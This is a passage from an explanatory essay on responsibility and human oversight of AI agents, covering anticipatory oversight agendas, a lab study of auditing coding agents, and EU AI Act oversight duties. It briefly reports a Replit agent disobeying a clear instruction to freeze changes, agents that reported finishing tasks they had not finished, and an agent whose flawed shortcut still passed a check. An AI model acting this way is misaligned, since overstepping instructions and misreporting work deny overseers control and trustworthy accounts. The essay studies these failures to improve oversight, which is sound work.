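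This is hard to reconcile with the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, since it makes her answerable for an event she could not have prevented. Baum and colleagues can reply that answerability is a lighter burden than blame, but employers and the public may not distinguish the two. Requiring users to answer first could turn people such as Summer Yue, whose email agent lost her instruction to wait, into moral crumple zones unless the companies behind the software have to answer at the same time.

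Baum and colleagues do hold those companies answerable for some failures. They distinguish four kinds.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something important or does not suit the task | The person who wrote it |
| Translation | The software cannot turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider of the software |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while it works | The provider |
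| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | The overseer if careless; the provider if the record is unusable |

The Replit case was a compliance failure, because the instruction to freeze all changes was clear and the agent disobeyed it. Yue's case is harder to classify, because the loss of her instruction could count as a failure of translation or of compliance. The provider would be accountable either way, but it may be unclear who the provider is, since OpenClaw is open-source software that can run on another company's language model. The account covers a single overseer and leaves systems with several agents or overseers to later work.

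One objection concerns moral luck, the idea that people's moral standing can depend on things they do not control. Two researchers could write identical agendas, yet only one might receive the unusual email that leads to a leak. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal moves this luck without removing it. They say each researcher is answerable for the agent's conduct however things turn out, and luck affects only whether the answer succeeds as a justification or an excuse. But Kiener's two conditions concern harm that has occurred, and only one of these researchers has a harm to explain, so luck still influences who is called to account.

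Another objection is that an organisation could create an illusion of control by keeping agendas, logs and a review schedule that nobody takes seriously. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements make such a pretence easier to detect, because a real agenda includes reasons and a real inspection involves looking for patterns. They concede that nothing in the proposal prevents the pretence. Detecting it would also require an outsider with access to the records.

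The records may be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems do not seem to meet their requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until the systems do.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Nobody has yet tested whether people are better at inspecting patterns than at judging single requests. A July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society gives some evidence of what oversight involves. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, and they divide oversight into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards.

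Auditing can take far longer than the task warrants. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious error. In one laboratory task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

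The lead researcher monitored the agents' work with a simple graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines for the two legs should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This is a much better cue than a scrolling log, but the graph can still look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong video frame. An agent can make this mistake by overlooking that one programming language numbers from zero and another from one. The laboratory checked the agents' work after each run rather than continuously, so the example shows what a useful cue looks like but not how well people monitor in real time.

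Steering, which comes closest to writing an agenda, also involved a tradeoff. The researchers compared short instructions with long ones that included intermediate steps and helper programs. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions but cost more to run with the long ones. The project's supervisor also worried that detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the test by doing the hard thinking for the agent. The head of the research group would face the same choice, because a brief agenda leaves more to the agent's discretion and a complete one could take as long to write as the emails.

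These observations come mainly from one laboratory and do not show how often agents make such errors. The experts there had time to examine the agents' methods, and most people with an email agent would probably check its work less.

Passi and Singh find that developers tend to add pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done. They recommend that organisations give anyone responsible for oversight time, training and authority, and specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or challenge a result.

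### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them. The two articles divide the work of oversight among three parties.

| Party | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|
| Provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context |
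| Deployer, which uses the system | Follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Overseer, whom the deployer assigns | Must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely |

In one scenario described by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, an employer uses software to score recorded job interviews and sets a pass mark, but receives no explanation of the scores. The Act treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so the provider would have to enable the overseer to interpret the scores, and the employer would have to choose someone competent to do so. A manager who could reject the software's list but had no way to judge it would not meet these requirements.

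Article 14 generally requires a human switch, not a gate. Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human gate. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. So the important decision can happen before a human reviewer sees the result, as when a surveillance robot filters what a guard sees.

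Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. Inspection would help the overseer understand and monitor the agent, and escalation triggers would help the overseer intervene. An agenda could supplement a stop button but not replace it, because the overseer would still need a way to stop the agent while it is working. Whether both together would be enough would depend on the system and its risks.

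Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's obligations. Baum and colleagues say it is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, the law would discourage deployers from writing one.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. The secretary agent would probably not count as high-risk, though the same software might if an employer used it to reject job applicants.

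### Who has authority, ability and responsibility

The proposals differ in whom they name and in what they give that person.

| Proposal | Who is named | Authority | Ability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Possibly nobody | Insufficient | Insufficient | None |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to guard against the harm | Not required | Not required at the time of the harm | Full answerability, without fault |
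| Tracking and tracing | At least one designer or user | Not specified | Understanding | Moral responsibility |
| Baum and colleagues | The person who delegates the task | To set and revise the agenda | Depends on the software and on time to inspect | Answerability, shared with the provider |
| Passi and Singh | Users, builders and deployers | The deployer should specify it | The builder and deployer should supply it | Shared |
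| Articles 14 and 26 | The overseer whom the deployer assigns | Required | Required | Legal duties fall on the provider and deployer |

The AI Act comes closest to giving one person both authority and ability, but it does not place the legal duties on that person. This reasonably protects employees, much as British law gives immunity to the user-in-charge of a self-driving car. Making the overseer personally liable would also give that person legal responsibility, but it would be fair only if the employer had provided the training, time and power to intervene.

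The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability can apply to each task separately, and it may be a mistake to look for one person who has all three for a whole system. The head of the research group can decide how much priority her students get, knows why that priority matters and can fairly answer for leaving it out of the agenda. She cannot make the agent obey the agenda, so the provider should answer for that. The four kinds of failure fit this division better than they fit the claim that she is answerable for every harm within her role.

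The provider is usually a company, though, and none of these proposals identifies who within it should have the authority to delay a release or change a design. Financial regulation is more specific. Although it did not save Knight Capital, the US market access rule requires a yearly certificate from the chief executive, who has the power to have the controls fixed.
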